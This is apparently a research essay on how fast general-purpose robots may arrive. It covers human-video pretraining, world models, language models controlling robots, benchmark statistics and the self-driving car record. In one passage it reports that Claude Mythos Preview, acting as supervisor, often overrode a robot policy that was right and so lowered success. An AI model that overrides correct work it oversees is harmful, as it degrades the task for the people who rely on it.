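For pretraining, an hour of human video was often more useful than an hour of robot data. In the hardest condition, models pretrained on 1,000 hours of human video succeeded in 25.9% of attempts, compared with 22.4% for models pretrained on 5,000 hours of robot recordings. The greater variety of the human video probably explains much of this advantage. Separately, Ma and colleagues built up to the same 5,000-hour dataset in two ways. One series covered all 2,288 tasks from the start, while the other covered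 only 62 tasks at 100 hours and added more as it grew. Performance improved more steeply in the second series but ended at the same level, which implies that the more varied datasets were better at small sizes.

Much of the benefit came from the recovered hand movements. After equal training on the same 1,000 hours of footage, a model that learned only to predict video succeeded in 13.0% of attempts on new backgrounds, while one that also had hand movements for about half of the footage succeeded in 34.8%. *Ego4WAM* (2026), however, reports that pretraining on 15,000 hours of video without movement labels improved results on the RoboDojo benchmark, and warns that reliable labels become harder to obtain as collections grow.

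Ma and colleagues found similar benefits on a real two-armed robot that stacked cups, folded towels, put objects in a drawer and tidied a desk. With 50 demonstrations per task, pretraining on human video raised average success from 57.5% to 87.5%. When the researchers changed the tablecloth or lighting, the model without human video succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts and the pretrained model in 27 of 40. Working in a new home would be a much harder test.

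The model trained only on human video needed robot demonstrations before it could control a robot. Ma and colleagues therefore trained a second model on both human video and 14,600 hours of robot data, then tested it on 20 real tasks without task-specific demonstrations. Adding 45,900 hours of human video raised the success rate from 20.0% with robot data alone to 30.5%.

Goldberg's main objection to learning from video is that software can't recover the three-dimensional movements of hands and fingers precisely enough. The *Open-HumanWAM* results weaken this objection for simple grasping, since movements estimated from ordinary internet video clearly helped. They do little to answer it for delicate work, because the sixteen numbers leave out most finger movements and all pressure. On RoboDojo's precision tasks, the model succeeded in 20.5% of attempts, narrowly the best of the 14 models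 compared, so robot data hadn't solved the problem either.

### World models

One of the two main ways developers use world models to choose a robot's movements is to build a world-action model, which predicts both the next stretch of video and the movements that would produce it. Ma and colleagues' models work this way. Generating the future video first, and then movements to match it, raised success on new backgrounds from 46.4% to 58.1% with the same training data.

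The second way is to plan by comparing possible futures. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, gave a robot a single image of the finished task. Their software proposes many sequences of actions, and the world model predicts the result of each one as a compressed description of the scene, z, instead of a full image. The robot then follows the sequence with the smallest distance to the goal:

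distance = |z_predicted − z_goal|

Zholus and colleagues trained models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters and fitted the prediction error to training compute C:

L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

E is the error floor, and A, α and γ are fitted constants. The γ term lets the error approach its floor faster than it would under an ordinary power law. When Zholus and colleagues fitted the curve to models with up to 2 billion parameters, it predicted the errors of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models two to three times more accurately than a power law did. This test is stronger evidence of predictable scaling than most robot studies provide, because it used models larger than those in the fit.

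Lower prediction error did not always produce better planning. On a simulated task that required reaching around an obstacle, some small models did better than larger ones when trained to predict two steps ahead. When Zholus and colleagues trained the models to predict ten steps ahead instead, performance rose much more regularly with compute. Models could move an arm to a target after about 10^20 FLOP of training, but none could push an object towards a target until about 10^22 FLOP.

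On a real arm, and with no further training for these tasks, the largest model grasped an object in 67% of attempts, lifted one in 50%, and picked one up and placed it elsewhere in 27%. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 scored 5%, 0% and 53%, although it followed written instructions instead of a goal image and had extra training on that type of robot setup. Planning took the 8-billion-parameter model several seconds on a cluster of data-centre chips, which is too slow for many jobs.

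RoboJEPA reduces the need for demonstrations of each new task, but it still needs a lot of robot data for pretraining. Its training set contained 6,692 hours of recordings that paired actions with their results. The fitted curve suggests that the largest model is already close to its error floor, so adding compute without better data or training methods would bring little further improvement.

Other companies also hope to reduce the need for robot data by pretraining on ordinary video. According to RoboPapers' *Causal Video Models Are Data-Efficient Robot Policy Learners*, the start-up Rhoda AI pretrains its model on hundreds of years of web video and can then teach it a new task with as little as 20 hours of robot data. Rhoda also found that better video prediction was associated with better performance on one factory task, which is encouraging but may not hold for other tasks. Twenty hours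 is not clearly an improvement, since GEN-1 needed only about one hour of robot data per task after pretraining on recordings of people.

O'Shei (2026), in *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics*, reports that a humanoid using Praxis-1, a model from the video company Runway, cleared a pile of warehouse planks in 6 of 10 attempts after only 30 minutes of examples. O'Shei questions whether such models can still work when unexpected contact makes the predicted video wrong. Half an hour of examples may teach a robot the usual sequence of movements but not what to do when a plank slips.

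### General-purpose language models

Language models could reduce the need for robot data the most, because they might control a robot without any training for the task. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of Claude and competing models on several robots, most of them simulated. The results depended heavily on what the model had to control.

When the models moved a simulated arm directly, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. Claude Mythos Preview did best. Its success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32% when it could use a cursor that identified the object at a chosen point and gave its distance. This simple position information removed much of the difficulty without any new robot data.

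Berman and colleagues also let the language models supervise MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model trained on robot data. This worked much better than direct control, but on 40 familiar tasks MolmoAct did worse with any of the supervisors than it did alone. Mythos Preview often overrode MolmoAct when MolmoAct was right. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all, some supervisors succeeded, but only Mythos Preview completed a significant share. This suggests that language models can extend a trained policy to tasks missing from its data, but are poor replacements for it on tasks it can already do.

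The models were also too slow to control a legged robot in real time, which would take about 83 decisions a second. They made only 0.2 to 0.4. Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while the models worked, but even then none could get a collapsed humanoid to stand up.

The evidence changed two months later with GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee got it to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm in five iterations. In Huxiu's account of other tests, Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. It also imitated a new task after seeing one video of a person doing it. It was too slow to control a four-legged robot's walking directly and lasted only five seconds.

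*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports similar strengths on a two-armed robot. Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts at a difficult object-selection test, compared with 30% for conventional control software. Each attempt cost about $5, and Toropov's team had to adjust for Astra's slow responses. Toropov works with Toloka, a company that sells AI training data, but the comparison supports the same conclusion as the puzzle test, that Astra is good at working out what to do and much worse at fine contact.

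It is unclear how much robot data Astra replaced. Huxiu says its abilities required no specialised robot training, but Vedder says that its pretraining included both egocentric video and teleoperation data, and credits those data for its ability to control robots. If so, Astra shows that a general-purpose model can use robot data well enough to do new tasks without more demonstrations, but not that a language model can learn physical skills from text and images alone.

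Newer tests may make it easier to separate understanding from practice. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) benchmarks models controlling a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises every task five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and is then tested on ten new scenes.

### Could frontier models bypass the scaling curves?

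Amelia Michael argues in *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* that forecasts based on current robot scaling curves could seriously underestimate future progress. The curves show how one kind of robot model performs as developers add data. A frontier model above some threshold of ability might make a different method work without much new robot data. Progress could then jump, as in a compute overhang, even if the curves remained accurate for the old method.

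Astra's results make the first steps of this argument more plausible. It can control simple arms and turn recordings of a real scene into a simulation, both of which Michael listed as possible routes. But training in the reconstructed scene still has to produce a policy that works better in reality, and Astra's failures with the puzzle piece involve the kind of contact that simulators also model poorly.

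Michael also gives reasons for doubt: coding agents have not yet dramatically sped up robotics, and ordinary scaling might produce highly capable robots before any bypass becomes available.

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* identifies problems that better software can't solve by itself. According to a comparison it quotes, an average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand, while NASA's Robonaut 2 hand can carry 9 and the advanced Shadow hand 4. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, while a Unitree robot hand has 94 sensors. AI could help design better sensors and artificial muscles, but engineers would still have to build prototypes and test, for example, whether a new sensor survives a month of heavy use.

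The best reply to the article is a reader's comment that people quickly learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control, so a sufficiently capable AI should be able to do at least as well with the same machine. The commenter recalls a video, probably more than ten years old, of a remotely controlled robot tidying a messy house. If people can already do a job through a robot, its hands and sensors are good enough for that job, and the remaining problem is control. Inference Magazine agrees that better use of current hardware would make some valuable tasks possible. The teleoperation argument doesn't refute the magazine's stronger claim that automating all physical work would require better hardware.

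### Which savings are real so far?

The clearest measured reductions in robot data are for walking and adapting to new scenes. Simulation supplies nearly all the practice for walking, and in one simulated test, human video cut the demonstrations needed to adapt to new scenes by up to a factor of ten. World models have also reduced the need for task-specific demonstrations, but RoboJEPA first needed thousands of hours of robot data. Astra does simple new tasks without demonstrations, and testing a version trained without teleoperation data would show how much of that ability depends on such data.

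All four substitutes remain unproven for precise work that involves contact. Forecasters can reasonably lower their estimates of how many demonstrations each new household task will need, but it would be premature to leave robot data out of their forecasts. There is a real chance that the substitutes will bypass the need for robot data and make progress much faster, but the argument for this provides no trend from which to calculate a date.

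## Why is there no trend line for robot capability?

Forecasters of language model capability can extend an existing trend. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the length of the software tasks a model could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Robotics has no record of similar length or quality. The first serious attempt to build one appeared in November 2026, and two models released eight days apart account for most of the recent rise it shows.

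### Why robots are hard to compare

A language benchmark is a fixed set of questions that a computer can give to any model. Runs are cheap enough to repeat, and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes about eight runs per model. Researchers can also give old models new questions to compare models released years apart on the same scale. Scores on different benchmarks rise together so closely that Epoch AI combines them into a single index, as its *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* explains.

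Robot tests meet few of these conditions. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested policies on three types of two-armed robot, with six tasks for each. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 succeeded in 22% of attempts on one type, 13% on another and 3% on the third. Because the tasks differed too, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the hardware. Before every attempt, a person had to match the objects on the table to a stored picture of the starting layout. Many companies also keep their best policies private, so outsiders can't retest them a year later.

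Robots are also usually trained on the tasks used to test them. *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), found that the best results on hard tasks came from models with extra training on those tasks. A score therefore reflects the amount of that training as well as the quality of the model. Company videos are even harder to compare. Some play at up to ten times real speed, and one that Rivière and Denain examined did not appear to show an autonomous robot.

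The standard test on RoboTwin takes a shortcut by pausing the simulated world while the model computes its answer. *A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) also tested its model with the simulator left running. The model succeeded less often, and a robot that waited for each answer stood idle 35% of the time.

### How many trials are enough?

A robot that succeeds in 18 of 20 trials has a measured success rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 68% to 99%. A robot with a true rate of 68% would still get 18 or more successes about one time in forty, and one with a true rate of 99% would get 18 or fewer about as rarely.

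Comparing two policies takes more trials, because both measurements are uncertain. If their true success rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of trials each one needs is roughly:

n = 7.8 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| True success rates | Trials needed for each policy |
|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | 17 |
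| 70% and 90% | 60 |
| 80% and 90% | 200 |
| 90% and 95% | 430 |
| 98% and 99% | 2,300 |

Twenty trials can therefore be enough to detect a breakthrough but not steady progress, and the final gains in reliability are the hardest to detect. RoboDojo's real-robot test gives each policy ten trials per task. A policy that fails all ten could still have a true success rate of up to 31%. In July 2026, the leading policy succeeded in 23 of its 180 trials across all tasks, and the runner-up succeeded in 13. Two equally good policies would differ by that much roughly one time in ten.

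### Shared tests

One solution is for laboratories to pool their robots. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) describes a network of seven academic institutions that use the same robot platform but choose their own tasks and settings. Evaluators compare policies in pairs. After more than 600 attempts with seven policies, the network ranked them more accurately than conventional centralised tests did. But a ranking doesn't measure how much useful work a policy can do.

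RoboArena also depends on volunteers. Paxton reports in *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* that some teams often left their assigned evaluations unfinished, and that the leaderboard now marks policies with few trials. One of the marked policies came from the Chinese company Spirit AI, which announced in June 2026 that it had taken first place, according to *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking* (Feng, 2026). Paxton compared three leaderboards and found that no policy led all three.

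Simulated tests allow many more trials, and they can rank policies well. NVIDIA reports that rankings on its simulated benchmark, RoboLab, correlate strongly with RoboArena's. But success rates from different suites can't be combined into one trend line. Xiaomi's model scored only 13.9% on RoboDojo, but *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports that it scored 74.5% on the simulated suite RoboCasa and 57.4% on the related RoboCasa365. A chart that switched suites would show a large rise or fall even if the model hadn't changed.

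### RoboDojo since July

By 15 September, PatchWAM, the model described in *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026), had beaten Xiaomi's July record on the simulated tasks and held the lead with 23.6%. In October, *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reported 32.3%. On 1 December, 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026) reported a leading score of 36% for a model from the Chinese company Manifold AI.

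General-purpose models improved the results further. GPT-6 Astra reached 22.5% without any robot training for the test, although *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) notes that it almost never succeeded where precision mattered. *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (2026) reports that its system, RoboDawn, scored 35.7% with no demonstrations and 47.2% with one, using up to 240 commands per attempt. Lowering the limit to 60 commands was enough by itself to cut the one-demonstration score by 16 percentage points, to 31.2%.

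Expert human operators succeed in 76% of attempts at the simulated tasks. The best policy scored 8.8% on 3 July, and by 1 December the leading policy's odds of success (successes per failure) had risen almost sixfold. If the odds rose by the same factor over the next five months, the leading policy would match the human operators by about May 2027.

That date is not a sound forecast for robots in general. RoboDojo supplies 100 practice recordings for each of 34 tasks, and developers can study the public layouts. *A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation* reports that none of five leading robot policies succeeded in more than 1 of 400 attempts at the remaining eight tasks, which have no recordings of their own. The overall leader in early July scored 22 points out of 100 in standard scenes but only 1.6 when backgrounds, lighting, clutter and objects varied.

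### The first trend lines

The cleanest measurement of progress on real robots comes from XDOF, a robot infrastructure company. Its Ember-0 test has 16 tasks, including tying a knot and unfolding a T-shirt, with 30 attempts at each. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, in 41.2%. With 480 attempts per model, the 95% interval for the gain is about 16 to 27 percentage points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. General-purpose models make it easier to compare versions, because outsiders can rent them and run both on the same robots. XDOF expects models to saturate the test soon, which would end this trend line after only a few data points.

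Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) covers a longer period by combining results from many benchmarks. Playground, which offers evaluations to developers, uses these results to estimate each policy's odds of outscoring another on the same benchmark. The best policy's odds of outscoring π0, the leader in October 2024, doubled about every five months for two years. Since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks, and GPT-6.2 Astra's odds are now about 100 to 1.

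A policy that always did slightly better than π0 would have very high odds of beating it, so those odds don't mean that Astra is 100 times as capable. Playground's count of nearly solved tasks is easier to interpret. On five benchmarks it has tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in three months. The acceleration comes mostly from Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, while models built for robots remain on the slower trend.

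Models do much worse on whole jobs than on separate steps. 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) describes Robots' Last Exam, a simulated test in which models must make drinks or run a checkout from start to finish. When the models controlled two free-floating grippers, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 49% of 80 separate steps but only 2 of 16 whole jobs. The simulator sets up the correct starting position for each separate step, whereas in a whole job, a mistake such as a badly placed cup carries over to later steps. When nine models had to control a complete simulated robot, none finished any of the 16 jobs. Each model tried each job only once, so any one of them could still have a true success rate as high as 21%.

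### Epoch AI's survey of tasks

Rivière and Denain judged robots on 14 practical tasks in February 2026. They considered reliability, speed, cost and transfer, and placed each task on a five-level scale instead of looking for one number.

| Level | What robots had shown | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
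| Validated in lab | Most of the skills, with reasonable reliability in controlled settings | Sorting packages; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Real use in a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven value | Picking varied warehouse items; navigating underwater |

All three navigation tasks had reached at least pilot deployment. Of the 11 tasks that involve handling objects, only warehouse picking had reached production. Navigation tolerates small errors, and a warehouse can be arranged around the robot. A robot that does part of a task can also reach the market before one that does the whole task. Robots from DYNA Robotics folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed quality checks, but no company had deployed a robot for the full range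 of household laundry.

Transfer was rarely demonstrated. The main exceptions in the home were laundry and tidying, where Physical Intelligence's robots worked in new homes with new objects. Rivière and Denain advise against assuming transfer unless a test explicitly shows it. Their survey is more informative about practical usefulness than a leaderboard is, but it relies on judgement, and a robot can improve greatly without moving up a level. It also covers only one point in time, so it can't show a rate of progress until somebody repeats it.

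### METR's comparison across fields

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tried to put other fields on the same scale as software. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, that it completes half the time. Leaving out a correction for lucky guesses, METR's model of success is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

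Here h is the time horizon, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With β at 0.6, the average on METR's software tasks, a model succeeds at 35% of tasks twice as long as its horizon.

For software, mathematics and science questions, time horizons were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. The horizon for Tesla's driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold in five years, compared with about 380-fold if it doubled every seven months.

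The driving data came from a website that combines surveys of Tesla owners with records from two tracking apps. Drivers may have used the software only where they expected it to work. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead, but Waymo did not publish the necessary figures.

METR's robotics data were even thinner. METR took scores for 18 simulated tasks from the public leaderboard of the RLBench benchmark. It had no measurements of how long people needed to do the tasks, so it used the length of the recorded demonstrations. METR's text gives no time horizon or doubling time for robotics, and its list of future work includes collecting RLBench results for individual tasks. Its finding that no field showed clearly slower-than-exponential growth is therefore weak evidence about robots.

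Task length may also be the wrong measure of difficulty for a robot. METR leaves out benchmarks where longer tasks are barely harder, as it did with questions about videos. One of DYNA's robots folded napkins for 24 hours without human help, but no robot in Epoch AI's survey could yet connect cables inside a cramped PC case, which takes a person minutes.

### How the missing trend affects forecasts

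Suppose a robot succeeds in 12 of 20 trials, and its successor succeeds in 16 of 20 a year later. The odds of success have risen from 1.5 to 4. If they keep growing at that rate, robots will reach 99% success in a little over three years. But the 95% interval for the yearly change in the odds runs from a fall of about a third to an elevenfold rise, so robots could be getting worse or could be 16 months from 99% success.

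Poor measurement therefore makes both early and late dates harder to rule out. It is not evidence that progress is slow, and neither is a low score on a new test, since researchers tend to build tests around what current robots can't do. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the creator of an informal "Robot Olympics" said he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. Physical Intelligence completed many of his challenges within months, but its average success rate on them was about 52%, so a forecaster who counted them as solved would have overestimated what the robots could do.

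Even Playground's two trends lead to very different forecasts. On the hardest tasks in one real-robot benchmark, the best language model now succeeds about 10% of the time, at a cost of about $115 per completed task. Playground projects that in a year the best model would succeed 90% of the time if progress continues at the pace since September, but only about 25% of the time at the two-year pace.

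More shared testing could narrow that range. *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O'Shei, 2026) describes RoboColosseum, a plan to provide 10,000 hours of tests on more than 100 robots in 140 environments and to publish every attempt, including failures. Keeping some tasks and robots unchanged for several years, and retesting old policies alongside new ones, would help forecasters most.

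## Do self-driving cars show how long general-purpose robots will take?

Without a trend line to extend, forecasters can estimate how long a new case will take from a set of past cases, called a reference class. Self-driving cars are the obvious first case because they are robots that work among people, and their developers made promises with specific dates that anyone can check. A driverless taxi service opened to the public 13 years after the first convincing drives in traffic. Six years later, such services still account for a tiny share of driving.

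### From the desert to paid rides

In March 2004, the US military research agency DARPA offered a prize for a vehicle that could drive itself across about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best entry covered less than eight miles. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a similar course. In November 2007, six of 11 finalists completed a harder DARPA test in a mock town, where they had to obey traffic rules among other moving vehicles. Google hired several of the leading engineers and in 2009 started the project that became Waymo.

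The promises of the next decade were far too optimistic. In 2016, Ford planned to have cars without steering wheels in a ride-hailing service by 2021, but it shut down its self-driving venture in 2022. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promised a coast-to-coast autonomous drive by the end of 2017, and in 2019 predicted a million robotaxis within about a year. Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in one city in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat.

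Waymo sent a blind man alone through public streets in a prototype in October 2015, and opened its driverless service in the Phoenix suburbs to the public in October 2020. The lag depends on which demonstration counts as convincing:

| Demonstration | Years to public driverless service | Years to service in 15 US cities |
|---|---|---|
| Desert race, 2005 | 15 | 21 |
| Mock town with traffic, 2007 | 13 | 19 |
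| Passenger alone on public streets, 2015 | 5 | 11 |

The 2007 race is the closest match to today's robot demonstrations, which show most of the needed skills under favourable conditions. The mock town had no pedestrians, and the other cars had professional drivers.

### Driverless service in 2026

Waymo's expansion has become much faster. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than triple the year before, and went from six metropolitan areas in February 2026 to 15 cities by October. Waymo began opening gradually in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and six weeks later it announced that anyone could hail a car in San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*).

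Waymo doesn't publish its fleet size by city. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates, which include over 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, and add up to at least 3,600 nationwide. California's regulator provides firmer figures. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in the state in September, 50% more than a year earlier, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

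Other operators also carry passengers. Baidu opened driverless services to paying customers in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing in 2022, and reported 3.1 million driverless rides for the third quarter of 2025. Tesla is far behind. Its cars had driven 380,000 miles without a driver by late July 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026). Waymo's California cars cover roughly that distance in a day.

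Self-driving cars are not yet widely deployed. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter. If each of its cars elsewhere drives as much as one in California, Waymo's national total is about 230 million miles a year, or 0.007% of the 3.3 trillion miles that Americans drive. Reaching a tenth of US driving would take about seven years if Waymo's mileage tripled every year, as its rides did in 2025, and about 18 years if it grew 50% a year. Wide deployment, if that means a tenth of US driving, would then come 26 to 37 years after the 2007 race.

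Cost could slow that growth. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and some smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. Hubbard also found that Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their California miles without a passenger, up from 41.1% the quarter before. A robot can therefore be reliable enough for commercial use years before it becomes profitable.

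### How safe the cars are

The most useful independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read federal crash reports and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers in the same areas and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, based on about 50 million Waymo miles.

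ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's advantage over human drivers varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles, its crash rate was slightly higher than human drivers'. 凤凰网科技 reports that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, which helps explain why Waymo's were less severe.

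Waymo's own figures cover more driving and show a larger advantage. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports Waymo's estimate that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had. If that is an 82% reduction, it implies about 185 actual injury crashes, or one every 1.5 million miles.

### Why reliability took so long

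Small differences in reliability matter enormously over a long task. With n independent steps that each succeed with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^n:

| Success per step | 50-step task | 500-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 95% |

To succeed as often, a task ten times longer needs a failure rate per step about ten times lower. Driving is an extreme case. Waymo reported six collisions per million miles in California, counting any contact however minor, and its average ride with a passenger was 4.25 miles. That is about one collision per 39,000 rides. If each ride had 50 steps, no more than one step in two million could end in a collision.

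The robot scaling curves suggest that developing general-purpose robots through more data alone would be very expensive. Waymo relied on better sensors and conventional engineering as well as data. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) concludes that cameras alone are not enough. Goldberg points out that conventional software has separate modules, so engineers can test and fix each one without retraining everything else.

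Rare events make reliability hard to prove as well as to achieve. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car has a lower death rate, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take 50 years to cover that distance. Waymo passed 300 million autonomous miles only in October 2026, according to *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026). Until then, developers had to rely on simulation and on counts of less serious crashes, which are more common.

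A single failure can also be ruinous. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise ran driverless taxis in San Francisco until October 2023, when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked down. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work 14 months later.

Waymo's cars still rely on remote staff, who helped them 161,824 times in California in the third quarter. That is about once every 206 miles and 800 times as often as the cars collided with anything. So most of the time, a car that can't handle a situation stops safely and gets help. For a general-purpose robot, recognising that it is about to fail could matter as much as avoiding failure.

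### Waymo's scaling study

Self-driving cars also provide some of the best scaling evidence outside language. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues trained 84 Waymo models to predict the movements of cars, cyclists and pedestrians over the next 11 seconds from the previous five. The data came from 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. That is nearly as many hours as Generalist used to pretrain GEN-1, but the data covers only one activity.

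The models had between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. For each of seven compute budgets, Baniodeh and colleagues found the model size N and number of training examples D that gave the lowest loss. As training compute C grew, the best values followed:

N ∝ C^0.63 and D ∝ C^0.44

With ten times more compute, the best model is therefore about 4.3 times as large and trains on 2.8 times as many examples. At the same compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed far more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs a lot of driving data to learn the unusual cases. They cite an earlier study in which adding more examples of rare situations greatly improved performance. Small models are also practical because they can respond quickly on a car's own computer.

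Loss fell with compute along a power law with a floor, as it does for language, and the curve was already bending towards that floor. This could be because traffic is inherently unpredictable, but Baniodeh and colleagues think the more likely causes are limited data, overlapping examples and the simplified scene descriptions given to the models.

Baniodeh and colleagues also tested driving itself by adapting the models to control a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time. An attempt failed if the car caused a collision or if its progress along the route differed greatly from the human driver's. Failures fell steadily as training compute grew. This is better evidence that lower loss improves behaviour than most robot studies provide, because the models differed mainly in scale, whereas Cowling compared four types of policy. But the compute budgets span only a little over two orders of magnitude,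 which Baniodeh and colleagues consider too narrow a range to establish a power law for failures. The failure measure also depends partly on how closely the car matches the human driver's progress, so it doesn't measure safety alone.

Self-driving data had an advantage that robot manipulation data lacks. Waymo's sensors record every nearby vehicle, so each trip also captures other people's driving. Models trained only on other road users could predict the Waymo car's movements, and ten observed miles helped as much as two to three miles driven by Waymo's own staff. All the observations came from Waymo's cars, so footage from other sources may help less per mile.

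### Why robots might be quicker

Many robot errors do little harm. Goldberg reports that Ambi's sorting machines drop a package a few times an hour and that people help out when they do. Over four years, those machines sorted over 100 million packages in about 200,000 hours of operation, or roughly 500 an hour. If "a few" means three, they fail on about 0.6% of packages. Paying customers accept that rate, but a taxi that crashed on 0.6% of rides would never get a permit.

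Robot developers also have better tools than the 2007 teams did. Neural networks did not become good at recognising objects in photographs until about 2012, so several of the 13 years passed before a key part of the technology existed. Robot developers can now start with foundation models that already recognise objects and follow instructions. AI models might also help them design and test the next generation of robots.

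Robots can do useful narrow jobs before they are general-purpose. Evan Beard argues in *Many Small Steps for Robots, One Giant Leap for Mankind* (McCormick and Beard, 2026) that robots will spread gradually from predictable jobs to more varied ones, earning money and collecting data on the way. His company, Standard Bots, sells such robots and had more than 300 at work, with annualized revenue of $24 million. A robot can start by only driving screws, whereas a driverless taxi has to cope with almost everything on its streets from the first day. Robots are therefore likely to start work early, but one that only drives screws isn't general-purpose.

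### Why robots might be slower

A robot that handles objects has to make contact with things, which a good driver avoids. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Stopping is also a less reliable fallback for these robots. A car that can't handle a situation can usually pull over, but a robot halfway through lifting a hot pan can't simply stop. Remote help is harder too, because a person can suggest a route to a stopped car in seconds but may have to guide a robot's hands through the whole task.

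A general-purpose robot's tasks vary far more than a self-driving car's. McCormick and Beard list differences in the objects, surroundings, complexity of the task, people nearby, clarity of the instructions and ways things can go wrong. Ten variants of each of these six would give a million combinations. Waymo could reduce variety by choosing where to operate, and its Dallas service covers only about 130 square kilometres. A robot whose job was narrowed in this way would no longer be general-purpose.

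Cars were also a mature product long before they drove themselves. People already bought them, repaired them and drove them every day, so companies could record human driving with the same controls that the software would use. There is no comparable fleet of robots already in use to gather data. Robot hands also wear out, and a worn finger or loose joint changes how the same command moves an object. McCormick and Beard estimate that a developer needs 100 to 1,000 times as much data if it comes from different hardware. That is a seller's estimate, and the transfer between robot hands in EgoScale suggests that the increase can be smaller.

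Low-stakes errors and narrow jobs should shorten the wait for a first commercial service, but contact and variety should lengthen the wait between that service and a robot that can do most physical work. METR found that Tesla's driving software improved much more slowly than language models did, which is a further reason not to assume that progress in software will carry over to the physical world at the same speed.

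### Other reference classes

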